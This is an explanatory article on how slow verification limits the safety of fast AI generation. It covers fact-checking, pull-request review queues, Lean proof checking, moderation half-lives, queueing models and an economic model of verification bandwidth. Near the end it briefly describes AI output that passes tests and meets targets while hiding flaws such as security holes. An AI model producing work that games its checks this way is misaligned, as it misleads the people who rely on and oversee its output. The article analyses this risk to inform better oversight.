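# Fast generation and slow verification: when the speed of checking limits AI safety

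## What the delay between producing and checking is

Generative AI systems can write a news article, a research summary or a working program within minutes. Verification, which means finding out whether the result is true, correct or safe enough to act on, often takes longer. The verification delay is the time from when an item appears until a verdict on it takes effect. During that time, readers may believe a false post, or a company may run faulty code. Fact-checkers, software maintainers, security teams and AI researchers all face the delay, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want to check more items, some want to check more accurately, and others want to slow production or make its results easier to check.

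### Four items, from appearance to verdict

How much the delay matters depends on when an item starts to do harm, and that moment differs from one setting to the next.

| Item | It appears | It can start to do harm | A verdict takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False post | on publication | with the first reader who believes it | when readers see a correction or a platform removes the post |
| A model's long answer | on the user's screen | when the user acts on a false claim in it | when the user learns which claims are false |
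| AI-written pull request | on submission | after a merge, once people run the code | when maintainers merge or reject it |
| Newly found software flaw | on discovery, though the faulty code is older | when an attacker uses it, perhaps before anyone reports it | when users install a fix |

During the COVID-19 pandemic, before generative AI came into wide use, a pineapple importer posted a YouTube video full of medical misinformation. Jeff Yates, a journalist at the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada, estimated that the man spent 15 minutes on it. Yates spent three days checking it, because he had to take each claim separately, call experts, transcribe the interviews and write something that people would want to read. The video could mislead viewers during those three days, and afterwards it could still mislead anyone who didn't see his work.

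A single reader faces a similar problem with a long answer from a model. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators each judged 1,952 claims taken from model answers. Each claim took them about three minutes, even with up to ten candidate web pages already provided. At that pace, one person would need an hour to check an answer containing twenty claims.

A pull request is a proposed change to software, which maintainers review before they merge it. The developer Joel Reymont submitted an AI-generated pull request of more than 13,000 lines to add debugging support to the OCaml programming language. The maintainers rejected it over copyright, a shortage of reviewers and a poor fit with the project's practices, according to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*. The code never entered the official release, so any bugs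 in it harmed no OCaml users, but the maintainers lost time and users who wanted a debugger didn't get this one.

Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A flaw in its kernel, the core program that does the checking, could let a false proof through. Developers once fixed such a flaw four hours after its discovery, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The four hours don't include the time the flaw existed before it was discovered, and the fix helps only those who install it.

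### Four measures of a check

Delay is one of four measures of a check. The other three are checking capacity, the number of items a checker can handle in a given time; the detection rate, the share of bad items the check flags; and the false alarm rate, the share of good items it flags. Any of the four can be poor while the others are good. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them false, and tries four fact-checking desks, each with a single weakness.

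| Desk | Delay | Capacity per day | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Result for one day's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 days | 1,000 | 95% | 1% | flags 95 false posts, each after three days in circulation |
| Small | 1 hour | 50 | 95% | 1% | flags about 5 false posts and never looks at most of the rest |
| Lax | 1 hour | 1,000 | 20% | 1% | flags 20 false posts and clears 80 |
| Jumpy | 1 hour | 1,000 | 95% | 30% | flags 95 false posts and 270 true ones |

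The slow desk and the small desk are easy to confuse. The slow desk finishes as many posts each day as arrive, so it never falls further behind, but each post takes three days to get through. The small desk checks posts promptly but skips most of them. If it instead took every post in order of arrival, its backlog would grow by 950 a day, and the last post of the first day would wait nineteen days for its turn. The shortage of capacity would then cause a delay, even though each check would still take an hour.

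A slow check can also be inaccurate. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written research reports. The experts had proposed the research questions, in areas where they had published, and they knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. More time might have helped them, but the result is a reason not to treat an expert's verdict as the truth that a faster method has to match. How much harm a check prevents depends on all four measures and on how quickly a bad item does its damage.

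### Checking before and after release

When a check comes before release, an item has no effect until it passes. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), maintainers of Perl libraries describe such a check in their work with AI. A human maintainer reviews every pull request before merging it, whether a person or an AI drafted it. If review takes a week longer, users wait another week for a good change, but a bad change does no harm in the meantime.

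On social media platforms, posts mostly take effect at once and any check comes later. A slow check hardly affects a true post, but a false one goes on misleading people until the verdict arrives. Delay therefore does harm by leaving bad items in circulation, whereas in a system that checks before release, it reduces usefulness by holding back good ones.

Some items fall between the two. A pull request that fixes a security flaw waits for review like any other, but people are already using the flawed software, so they remain exposed during the review. A chatbot's user decides each time whether to check an answer before acting on it.

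Researchers who work with AI make that choice many times a day. When they choose badly, they build up verification debt, which *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary from November by Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), defines as the checking that remains to be done before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. Under this definition, delay alone creates no debt. A speculative idea can stay unchecked for months, provided that everyone can see it is provisional. The debt begins when somebody designs an experiment around the idea or uses it as a premise for another claim, and each further step that depends on it makes an error more damaging and harder to trace.

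Celik and Al-Hashimi propose "decision gates" for this. Before a project moves to its next stage, the team checks the claims on which that stage depends, or a named person openly accepts the remaining debt. Between gates, people can explore as fast as they like. A gate is in effect a check before release, made when someone is about to rely on an item instead of when the item first appears, so the team doesn't have to check ideas it will drop anyway. It is not yet known whether gates work in practice. The commentary reports no trial, and Celik and Al-Hashimi themselves warn that researchers come to mistake familiarity with a line of reasoning for understanding.

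### Brandolini's law

Long before AI, people complained that falsehood has an advantage over truth. Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it", so people learn the truth too late for it to matter. The best-known modern version is by the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, who wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy needed to produce it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched a television argument between Silvio Berlusconi, the former prime minister, and the journalist Marco Travaglio. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the remark spread widely after someone posted a photograph of his talk at a conference in May 2014.

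Swift was writing about time and Brandolini about effort. A claim that takes more effort to check also takes longer when one person does all the checking, as Yates did, but a large newsroom could put ten people on a laborious claim and answer it the same afternoon.

People soon called the remark a law. Climate Home News' *Climate scientists urged to fight back against ‘bullshit’* reports that the environmental scientist Phil Williamson, writing in *Nature* in 2016, expected most researchers who had challenged ill-informed journalists online to know it. But Brandolini had not measured anything. In the newsletter *Brandolini's Law*, Itamar calls it a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and prefers the weaker claim that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Even that claim is in tension with the common assumption in AI safety that checking is easier than producing.

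*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the gap. It used seven language models to generate misleading news articles and an AI agent with web search to fact-check them. An article cost 1.45 US cents to generate on average and 17.86 cents to check, which is 12.4 times as much. This is close to Brandolini's order of magnitude, but the match depends partly on prices. Checking cost about 15 to 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, while generation cost from 0.13 cents with Grok-4.1-Fast to 4.34 cents with Gemini-3.1-Pro, so the ratio ranged from 169 down to 3.6. Search fees made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost, so a cheaper search service would also shrink the ratio. The paper measured money spent on a machine, from which it is hard to estimate how many hours a human fact-checker would need.

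### What generative AI changed

Writing used to be slow enough to limit how much reviewers had to check. In an essay on what he calls AI asymmetry, Martin Monperrus points out that code review worked because no developer could write ten thousand meaningful lines in a day. AI removed that limit, but it has done much less to shorten the time a person needs to read and judge the result.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compares how long it takes to code interview transcripts, or assign labels to them, with and without AI. Human experts took an average of 7.5 hours to code 150 transcripts. The paper calculates that a user of the AI tool in KoboToolbox, a data platform, would take 25 minutes to request the same analyses, about 94% less time. The calculation leaves out verification because good practice requires it whether a person or an AI does the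 coding. As an illustration, if verification took three hours in either case, the whole job would shrink from 10.5 hours to just under 3.5, a cut of about two-thirds, and verification's share of the total time would rise from 29% to 88%.

Open-source projects already face this gap between producing and checking. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a thread on the forum of the software company Modular, one contributor estimated that a small feature would take about an hour by hand or five minutes with AI, and conceded that a maintainer would have to review it in both cases. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the LLVM compiler project, borrows the writer Nadia Eghbal's term "extractive contributions" for contributions that take more effort to review and merge than they are worth to a project's producers. The term applies equally to work done without AI, but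 AI lets people produce such contributions much faster.

Monperrus argues that human reviewers who face machine-speed output will cut corners and end up rubber-stamping it, so AI should do the reviewing as well as the writing. He states this as a general rule and gives no data for it. The Perl maintainers are attempting what he considers hopeless by requiring a human to review every pull request. But there were 575 pull requests in three weeks, or about 27 a day, and the requirement does not determine how closely reviewers read each one.

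### Why length is a poor guide

Celik and Al-Hashimi advise against estimating the burden on checkers from the volume of output. A brief reply may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. They say the time depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence exists, what the checker already knows and what would follow from an error. They argue this from reasoning rather than measurements, but findings from software also suggest that volume is an unreliable guide. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites earlier studies that disagree. One concluded that shorter pull requests on GitHub get faster reviews. Another, of 97,463 pull requests from 30 projects, could not establish that more lines of code mean a longer wait.

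A checker's knowledge can matter more than the number of lines to check. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a thread on OCaml's forum about the rejected debugging code, a developer who was working on a similar version recognised the code as largely a copy of work on OxCaml, a variant of the language. Even the missing features were the same. A reviewer without that background would have had to read far more to reach the same view.

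Mathematics provides the extreme case. On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in 27 minutes 42 seconds, both on powerful machines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Most of that day went to compiling the code, exporting the proof and confirming with separate tools that it proved the right theorem. They could move so fast because experts had already carefully reviewed the statement of the hypothesis, which is two lines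 long, in Lean's shared library Mathlib. If Alpöge had written his own version of the statement, checking it might well have taken longer than checking the rest of the proof.

Without automated checkers, people have to check the work by reading it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well AI can verify mathematics, required more than 500 hours of human labour to mark AI-written solutions step by step, even though the annotators had the official solutions.

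People still have to assess a proof after a computer has checked it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that the results were fully formulated in Lean. A month later, according to Celik and Al-Hashimi, mathematicians were still digesting the manuscript when OpenAI released more than 700 others. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people have to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem and what the proof adds to mathematics, so the verification delay can last months after the computer has finished.

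## How to tell whether speed or accuracy is the limit

A platform that wants fewer people to believe false posts can try to reach its verdicts sooner or to catch more of the false posts. The better choice depends on the binding constraint, the factor whose improvement would reduce harm most with the others unchanged. The simple model that follows is an illustration made for this text, not an established result. It shows why the same check can be far too slow for one kind of item and fast enough for another.

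### Harm that halves

Take a check after release, as on social media. An item's harm half-life, h, is the time in which it does half of the harm it still has to do if nobody stops it. A post with a half-life of two hours does half its harm in the first two hours, a quarter in the next two and an eighth in the two after that. After T hours, the share of harm still to come is 2^(−T/h). Suppose that a check flags a share s of the bad items, and that each verdict takes effect after T hours and stops all later harm. Then:

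share of harm prevented = s × 2^(−T/h)

The table applies this to a check with a detection rate of 80% and a delay of 16 hours.

| Harm half-life | Prevented now | With perfect detection | With half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.31% | 0.39% | 5% |
| 30 days | 79% | 98% | 79% |

If the harm has a half-life of two hours, only 1/256 of it is still to come when the check finishes after 16 hours. Perfect detection would catch the posts that the check now misses, but just as late. Halving the delay would leave 1/16 of the harm to prevent, which is sixteen times as much. If the half-life is 30 days, more than 98% of the harm is still to come after 16 hours. Halving the delay would then prevent only about half a percentage point more of the harm, while perfect detection would prevent almost twenty points more.

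Between these extremes, a 1% cut in the delay T prevents more harm than a 1% rise in the detection rate once T exceeds about 1.44 times the half-life h. A 1% rise in the detection rate, say from 80% to 80.8%, raises the harm prevented by 1%. A 1% cut in the delay raises it by about 0.69 × T/h percent, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and this exceeds 1% when T is greater than h/0.69, or about 1.44h. The threshold is just under three hours for a half-life of two hours, and 43 days for a half-life of 30 days.

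This test compares equal percentage improvements in delay and detection, but in practice the two are rarely equally hard to achieve. If cutting the delay by 1% takes ten times the resources of raising detection by 1%, the threshold for T rises from 1.44h to 14.4h. Checks also differ in how much their detection can improve. For a check that already catches 80% of bad items, perfect detection would raise the benefit by only a quarter, so halving the delay is better once T exceeds about 0.64h. For a check that catches only 20%, perfect detection would multiply the benefit by five, so halving the delay is better only once T exceeds about 4.6h.

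Checking capacity affects the formula through s, because checkers cannot flag posts they never look at. For the small desk in the earlier example, s is only about 5%. A quick first screen can raise s by directing the desk to suspicious posts. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) calculates how much a quick, unreliable screen can add when the number of careful checks is fixed. The extra benefit grows at best with the square root of the number of items screened, so doubling it takes at least four times as much screening.

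### Half-lives on social media

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) quotes measured half-lives for posts on six platforms. These describe how fast people respond to a post, which is only a stand-in for harm. If responses halved at a steady rate, the half-lives would imply the following.

| Platform | Half-life of a post | Speed matters more beyond a delay of | Still to come after 24 hours |
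|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 35 minutes | almost nothing |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 2.5 hours | less than 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 29 hours | 44% |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 35 hours | 50% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 13 days | 92% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 5.4 months | 99% |

A single deadline for all platforms would thus be far too late for Twitter and needlessly hasty for Pinterest.

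Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured the effect of post removals on Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They tracked posts by 2,551 American news publishers and noted which posts disappeared. Posts received 90% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, the removed posts had been up for a median of 21 hours, and removal prevented 21% of their predicted engagement.

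The halving model comes close to that 21%. If 90% of engagement arrives within 30 hours, the half-life is about nine hours, and 20% of engagement is still to come after 21 hours. The match is partly luck, since actual delays varied widely around the median. The 21% also covers only posts that were removed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Facebook or the publisher removed them. Removing posts earlier would have raised this percentage, but finding more bad posts would not have. On January 12, Facebook began removing older posts, and these 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of predicted engagement.

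A later study of news posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), put the prevented share at 24% to 30%. Most of the removed posts were spam, according to Northeastern University (2025). Edelson concluded there that moderation has to work "at the same speed as the content algorithm recommends things to people".

### When the halving slows down

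Nine hours is about five times the Facebook half-life in the table. The two figures come from different posts, but such gaps also have a more general cause. Responses arrive in a rush and then trickle in for weeks, so the half-life lengthens as a post ages. Schneider and Rizoiu use a curve with this shape, and estimate that half of the direct responses to tweets with the hashtag #americafirst typically arrive within 14 minutes. If the half-life stayed at 14 minutes, almost no responses would be left to prevent after a day. On their curve, about 19% are still to come after a day, and half of those arrive over the next four weeks.

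A verdict that takes a day can therefore still do some good. Schneider and Rizoiu estimate that removing a harmful tweet after 24 hours would prevent 13% of the harmful posts that descend from it for #americafirst, and 29% for #climatescam. The #climatescam figure is higher because each of those tweets sets off more tweets, which set off others in turn, and removing the first also prevents the later ones that would have followed from it.

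The 1.44h test needs the half-life at the time the verdict arrives, not the one at publication. For posts like these, the half-life at publication is 14 minutes, which makes a 24-hour delay look like an overwhelming case for speed. By the time the verdict arrives, the half-life is four weeks and the test favours accuracy. On the curve itself, a 1% cut in the delay would save only about 0.2% more of the responses. But cutting the delay from 24 hours to one would raise the share of responses still to come from 19% to 37%, a larger gain than a check with 80% detection could make by becoming perfect.

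Averages can also mislead about delay. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of about 10,000 users in which the platform removes each illegal post after a random delay with a set average. Removal cut illegal content and users' exposure to it by 95% to 100% when the average delay was below nine hours, but it cut exposure by only about 60% when the average was a day. Using platforms' own reports for 2024, they estimated average delays ranging from 6 days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube.

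When delays vary randomly, a slow check prevents more harm than the simple formula predicts. The first example had 80% detection, an average delay of 16 hours and a half-life of two hours. If the delays vary in the way that Truong and colleagues assume, the check prevents 12% of the harm instead of 0.31%, because a few verdicts arrive within the first hour or two and account for most of the harm prevented. Halving the average delay raises the figure to 21%, while perfect detection raises it to 15%, so speed still helps more, but by a much smaller margin. A platform could also gain by checking the fastest-spreading posts first, even if its average delay stayed the same.

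### Queues before release

In a check before release, the detection rate decides how much harm gets through, however long the check takes.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a case in which accuracy is the limit. An AI system proposes new results, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system trains on those the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of valid results and 1% of invalid ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are new and valid and the rest are invalid, the verifier accepts 90 valid results and 9 invalid ones. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only 5 in 1,000 are valid, it accepts four or five valid results and about ten invalid ones. A verifier that worked twice as fast would double both numbers without changing the proportion.

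The delay for good items can grow suddenly. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten items a day and receives eight. The reviewer has a fifth of the day to spare, but items still have to wait because they arrive in bunches and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random checking times, the average time from arrival to verdict is 1/(capacity − arrivals). Here that is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. In an eight-hour working day, the average item would spend 48 minutes under review and more than three hours waiting.

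A result called Little's law connects this delay to the size of the pile. As Little and Graves (2008) explain in *Little's Law*, it relates the average number of items in a system to the average time they spend there, through the rate of arrivals:

items in the system = arrivals per day × days in the system

If eight items arrive a day and each stays with the reviewer for half a day, the reviewer has four items at a typical moment. A team can use this relationship, Little's law, to estimate its average delay without timing anything, by dividing the number of open items by the number that arrive each day. The Perl maintainers received about 27 pull requests a day, so if 54 were open at a typical moment, each would take two days on average. The law describes long-run averages, so the estimate is misleading while a backlog is still growing.

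If arrivals rise by 23%, to 9.84 a day, the reviewer can still keep up, but the average time per item rises from half a day to more than six days, and the pile grows from 4 items to about 61. An increase of this size is realistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Above ten arrivals a day, the average time never stabilizes. At twelve a day, the backlog grows by two items every day while the inflow lasts.

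Variation in the time each item takes matters as well as the average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare a team that does each task by hand, in about an hour, with a team that reviews AI drafts. Each draft takes half an hour to review, but 15% contain an error that the review misses and that later takes more than two hours to repair. The AI team spends an average of only 51 minutes per task. But if a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes before work on it begins, compared with 33 minutes for the team working by hand, because each long repair delays every task behind it. The AI team's waits become shorter only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. The inputs are chosen values, not measurements from real teams, but the formula is a standard result about queues.

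### Three sources of delay

An item may have to wait for a free checker, for the check itself, and for events to show whether it was good or bad.

Adding reviewers can shorten queues considerably. If a second reviewer joins one who receives 9.84 items a day, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check drops from over six days to about an hour. Hiring helps less when the load keeps growing. In Naito's model of an institution whose review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Hiring also cannot shorten the check itself. Even with a hundred reviewers, each item would still take 48 minutes unless several people could share the work on it.

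A tool that halved the working time to 24 minutes per item would also shorten the queue, because the same reviewer could handle twenty items a day. With 9.84 arrivals a day, the average total time would be about 47 minutes, slightly less than with the second reviewer. This assumes the tool doesn't miss more errors or raise false alarms that someone has to clear.

Neither remedy helps when the answer depends on future events. Nobody can yet confirm a forecast for next year, and some software faults appear only when a user does something no tester thought of. Bartolucci and Vivo's model allows for this. In it, longer review lowers the chance of missing an error towards a minimum that may be above zero, and the remaining errors are found later through use, an audit or a customer's complaint. Until then, people can limit how much depends on the item, as Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend for unverified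 research claims.

A team that doesn't know which kind of delay it has may choose the wrong remedy. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms report a median response time of less than 24 hours after a notice of illegal content. Since the full delays run to weeks or months, much of that time must pass before anyone notices the post. Hiring more staff to handle complaints would hardly shorten that part. A platform that relies on complaints has to wait for someone to report the post. If it chooses to search for illegal posts itself, the delay depends on its tools and staff.

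### What hurrying costs

Checkers can also save working time by hurrying, but they usually make more errors when they do. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff, and Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes it as nearly universal, in animals from insects to primates. The standard explanation is that a decision maker gathers uncertain evidence until the total for one option reaches a set level. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014) explains that lowering this level speeds up decisions but gives chance more influence over which option reaches it.

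Most of those experiments involve simple choices, so patent offices provide closer evidence. US patent examiners get fewer hours per application as they rise in grade. Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million applications and found that examiners at GS-14, a senior grade, had a 29% higher grant rate than those at GS-7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). They estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. A higher grant rate alone doesn't prove that examiners miss more flaws, because experienced examiners may also reject fewer good applications. But Naito cites research finding that after a promotion cuts an examiner's hours, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

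Time pressure can also cause false alarms. Truong and colleagues warn that short legal deadlines for removing posts, backed by fines, give platforms a reason to delete lawful posts when in doubt. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge's ruling.

The pressure to hurry is greatest when the queue is long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer examines an AI draft only if the risk of an error justifies delaying everything else in line. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the reviewer's threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Drafts with a 25% chance of error then pass without review. The detection rate falls because of a shortage of capacity, even though no one is lazy or careless, but an outsider who looked only at the missed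 errors might conclude that the team needed better training.

The best length for a check also depends on the half-life. Suppose that each hour of checking finds half of the remaining bad posts, and that the verdict takes effect as soon as the check ends. For posts with a half-life of two hours, the best check lasts about 1 hour 35 minutes, finds two-thirds of the bad posts and prevents 38% of the harm. For posts with a half-life of 30 days, the best check lasts nine and a half hours, finds nearly all of the bad posts and prevents 99% of the harm. Using the longer check on posts with the two-hour half-life would prevent less than 4% of the harm, and using the shorter check on posts with the 30-day half-life would prevent only two-thirds.

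*Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence* (2023) describes the same pattern in animals that must choose when to act. Waiting at first improves their estimate of the best moment, but if they wait too long, that moment has probably passed. In a queue, a longer check also delays the items behind it. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) accounts for this delay in automated systems that can consult several sources before classifying an item. Such a system should consult another source only if the gain in accuracy justifies the added traffic.

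### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that a verdict stops all later harm, but few verdicts do. Some readers never see a correction, and others have already copied the post. If a correction reaches only a quarter of the people who would otherwise believe the claim, even an instant and perfect check prevents at most 25% of the harm, and reaching more readers may help more than improving speed or accuracy. The published models make similar assumptions. Truong and colleagues assume that a removed post disappears from every feed, although platforms sometimes block illegal content only in the countries where it is illegal. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that the platform also removes every harmful post that descends from the original, each after the same delay.

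The formula also treats past harm as permanent. A bank that discovers a mistaken charge after a month can refund it, so a late verdict still repairs much of the damage, and the formula overstates the harm from delay. When harm is irreversible, much of it may occur at a single moment. A false claim about a candidate, for example, can do most of its damage by election day. Cutting the delay from ten days to five achieves almost nothing if the vote is three days away, but may prevent most of the damage if it is seven days away. *When transparency falls short*, an audit of platforms around an election in 2024, found that delays on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and others rose after the vote, which suggests that they may have dealt with posts from the election period only once it was over. No check after release is fast enough for an item that does all its harm the first time someone uses it, as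 working instructions for a weapon might.

Finally, h, s and the number of arrivals can change because producers respond to the check. Truong and colleagues note that users may post less illegal content when platforms remove it faster, which would make speed more valuable than their simulation implies. But a spammer who expects removal within an hour can shorten the half-life by using more accounts to reach the same audience in half the time. A spammer who learns what the check looks for can also lower the check's detection rate. Honest contributors also adapt. Suppose the reviewer with eight arrivals a day gets a tool that raises capacity from ten items a day to twelve. The average delay first falls from half a day to a quarter. If the faster service then attracts two more submissions a day, the delay returns to half a day, though the reviewer now handles ten items a day instead of eight.

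## The view that checking capacity is the limit

A company with enough money can start a thousand more AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) in an afternoon, but it cannot find a thousand more experienced engineers or auditors to check their work that quickly, because experience takes years to build. People who see checking capacity as the limit start from this difference and argue that a more accurate checker does little good if most work never reaches a competent checker.

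Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) turn this argument into an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They hold that "human verification bandwidth", the amount of work that people can check and take responsibility for, has replaced intelligence as the limit on growth.

### Two costs and the gap between them

In the model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

cost to automate = information the task requires ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

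cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost to verify depends on the people who check the work and on feedback time, which is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. A compiler reveals some programming errors within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost even if the expert spends only an hour on the check, because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. The cost to verify includes two of the sources of delay described earlier, a shortage of checkers and a wait for events.

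A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when the check costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | machines do the work and people check it | machines can do the work, but nobody can afford to check it |
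| **Expensive to automate** | people do the work and others can check it | people do the work and rely on their own judgment |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The name comes from the ideas that a machine can learn any task on which someone can measure success, and that checking a task means measuring the result afterwards.

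The simplified version of the model gives the following figures for invented starting values, assuming that tasks that are harder to automate also take proportionally longer to give feedback.

| | Machines can do cheaply | People can afford to check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| Computing power doubles | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| It doubles again | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
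| Experience then falls by a quarter | 100% | 30% | 70 points |

The gap is a difference between two totals, so it can be zero even when some of the tasks machines can do are too expensive to check. For example, if machines can do 40% of tasks and people can check 40%, the gap is zero. But if people can check only half of the tasks that machines can do, 20% of all tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from these tasks, and use the gap as a rough gauge of it.

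They expect experience to fall for two reasons. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and firms are giving that routine work to machines. Whenever senior staff correct a machine, they produce training data that helps to automate their own specialty. To support the first reason, they cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding is about employment and doesn't show that the next generation of experts will be worse at checking work.

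### Why firms deploy work that nobody has checked

Catalini and colleagues argue that when checkers are scarce, firms will skip the check rather than let it slow their use of AI. The first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose users could judge the results in seconds. Longer tasks take longer to check, but competing firms still gain by automating them.

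An invented example shows the incentive. A task costs $100 to do by hand, and work done by hand contains no mistakes. An agent does the task for $5, but one time in ten it makes a mistake that causes $2,000 of harm, an average of $200 per task. A check that catches every mistake costs $50. The firm has to pay for only a tenth of any harm.

| | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $100 | $100 |
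| Agent, with a check | $55 | $55 |
| Agent, without a check | $25 | $205 |

The firm saves $30 per task by skipping the check, and other people bear $180 of expected harm. If the firm paid for all the harm, the unchecked task would cost it $205, so it would buy the check. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues want strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms willing to spend more on verification. They add that firms underinvest even in checks that teach everyone something, because competitors can use the resulting tools and knowledge without paying for them.

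They call the unchecked, misaligned output a "Trojan Horse" externality. The work passes its tests and meets its targets but doesn't do what people wanted. For example, a program may pass every test but contain a security hole that nobody tested for. The damage appears only after the feedback time has passed, and by then the firm may have built a lot on top of the flawed work.

This is a plausible account of why firms take such risks, but it only partly fits the capacity view. In the example, the firm could buy a check for $50 but doesn't want one. Training more checkers would change its decision only if it brought the price below $20, the harm that a check saves the firm. Capacity becomes the limit once firms want checks and have to compete for the few people who can perform them.

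### How far a fixed budget goes

Avestimehr and colleagues also use their model of AI discovery to calculate how many proposed results, or candidates, a fixed budget can cover. They assume that every candidate gets a check and that generating and checking each have a stable average cost. Then, rounding down:

candidates checked = budget ÷ (cost to generate one + cost to check one)

Huang and colleagues' average prices for misleading news articles, 1.45 cents to generate one and 17.86 cents to check it, can serve as an illustration. With a budget of $1,000:

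| | Candidates checked |
|---|---|
| At those prices | 5,178 |
| If generation were free | 5,599 |
| If checking cost half as much | 9,633 |

The imbalance is greater if a human expert charges $50 per check. The same budget then covers 19 articles, and free generation would raise that to only 20. When checking costs far more than generating, cheaper generation adds almost nothing to the number of results people can rely on.

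Avestimehr and colleagues predict the number of discoveries by multiplying the number of candidates, the share of them that are new and valid, and the share of those that the verifier accepts. This assumes that few candidates in a batch duplicate one another. If 10% of the 5,178 candidates are new and valid, and the verifier accepts 90% of these, the budget yields about 466 discoveries.

The number of discoveries that $1,000 yields falls sharply as easy ones run out. The verifier in the earlier example at first accepted one invalid result for every ten valid ones. Once only 5 in 1,000 candidates are new and valid, it must cut the share of invalid results it accepts from 1% to about 0.045% to keep that ratio. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest that such errors shrink as a power of the effort spent on each check. If halving the errors takes twice the effort, each check now costs 22 times as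 much, so the $1,000 covers about 250 candidates and yields about one discovery. Because greater accuracy reduces the number of candidates that can be checked, the limits on accuracy and capacity are not always separate. The calculation covers only quantity and cost, since the framework leaves out how long verification takes.

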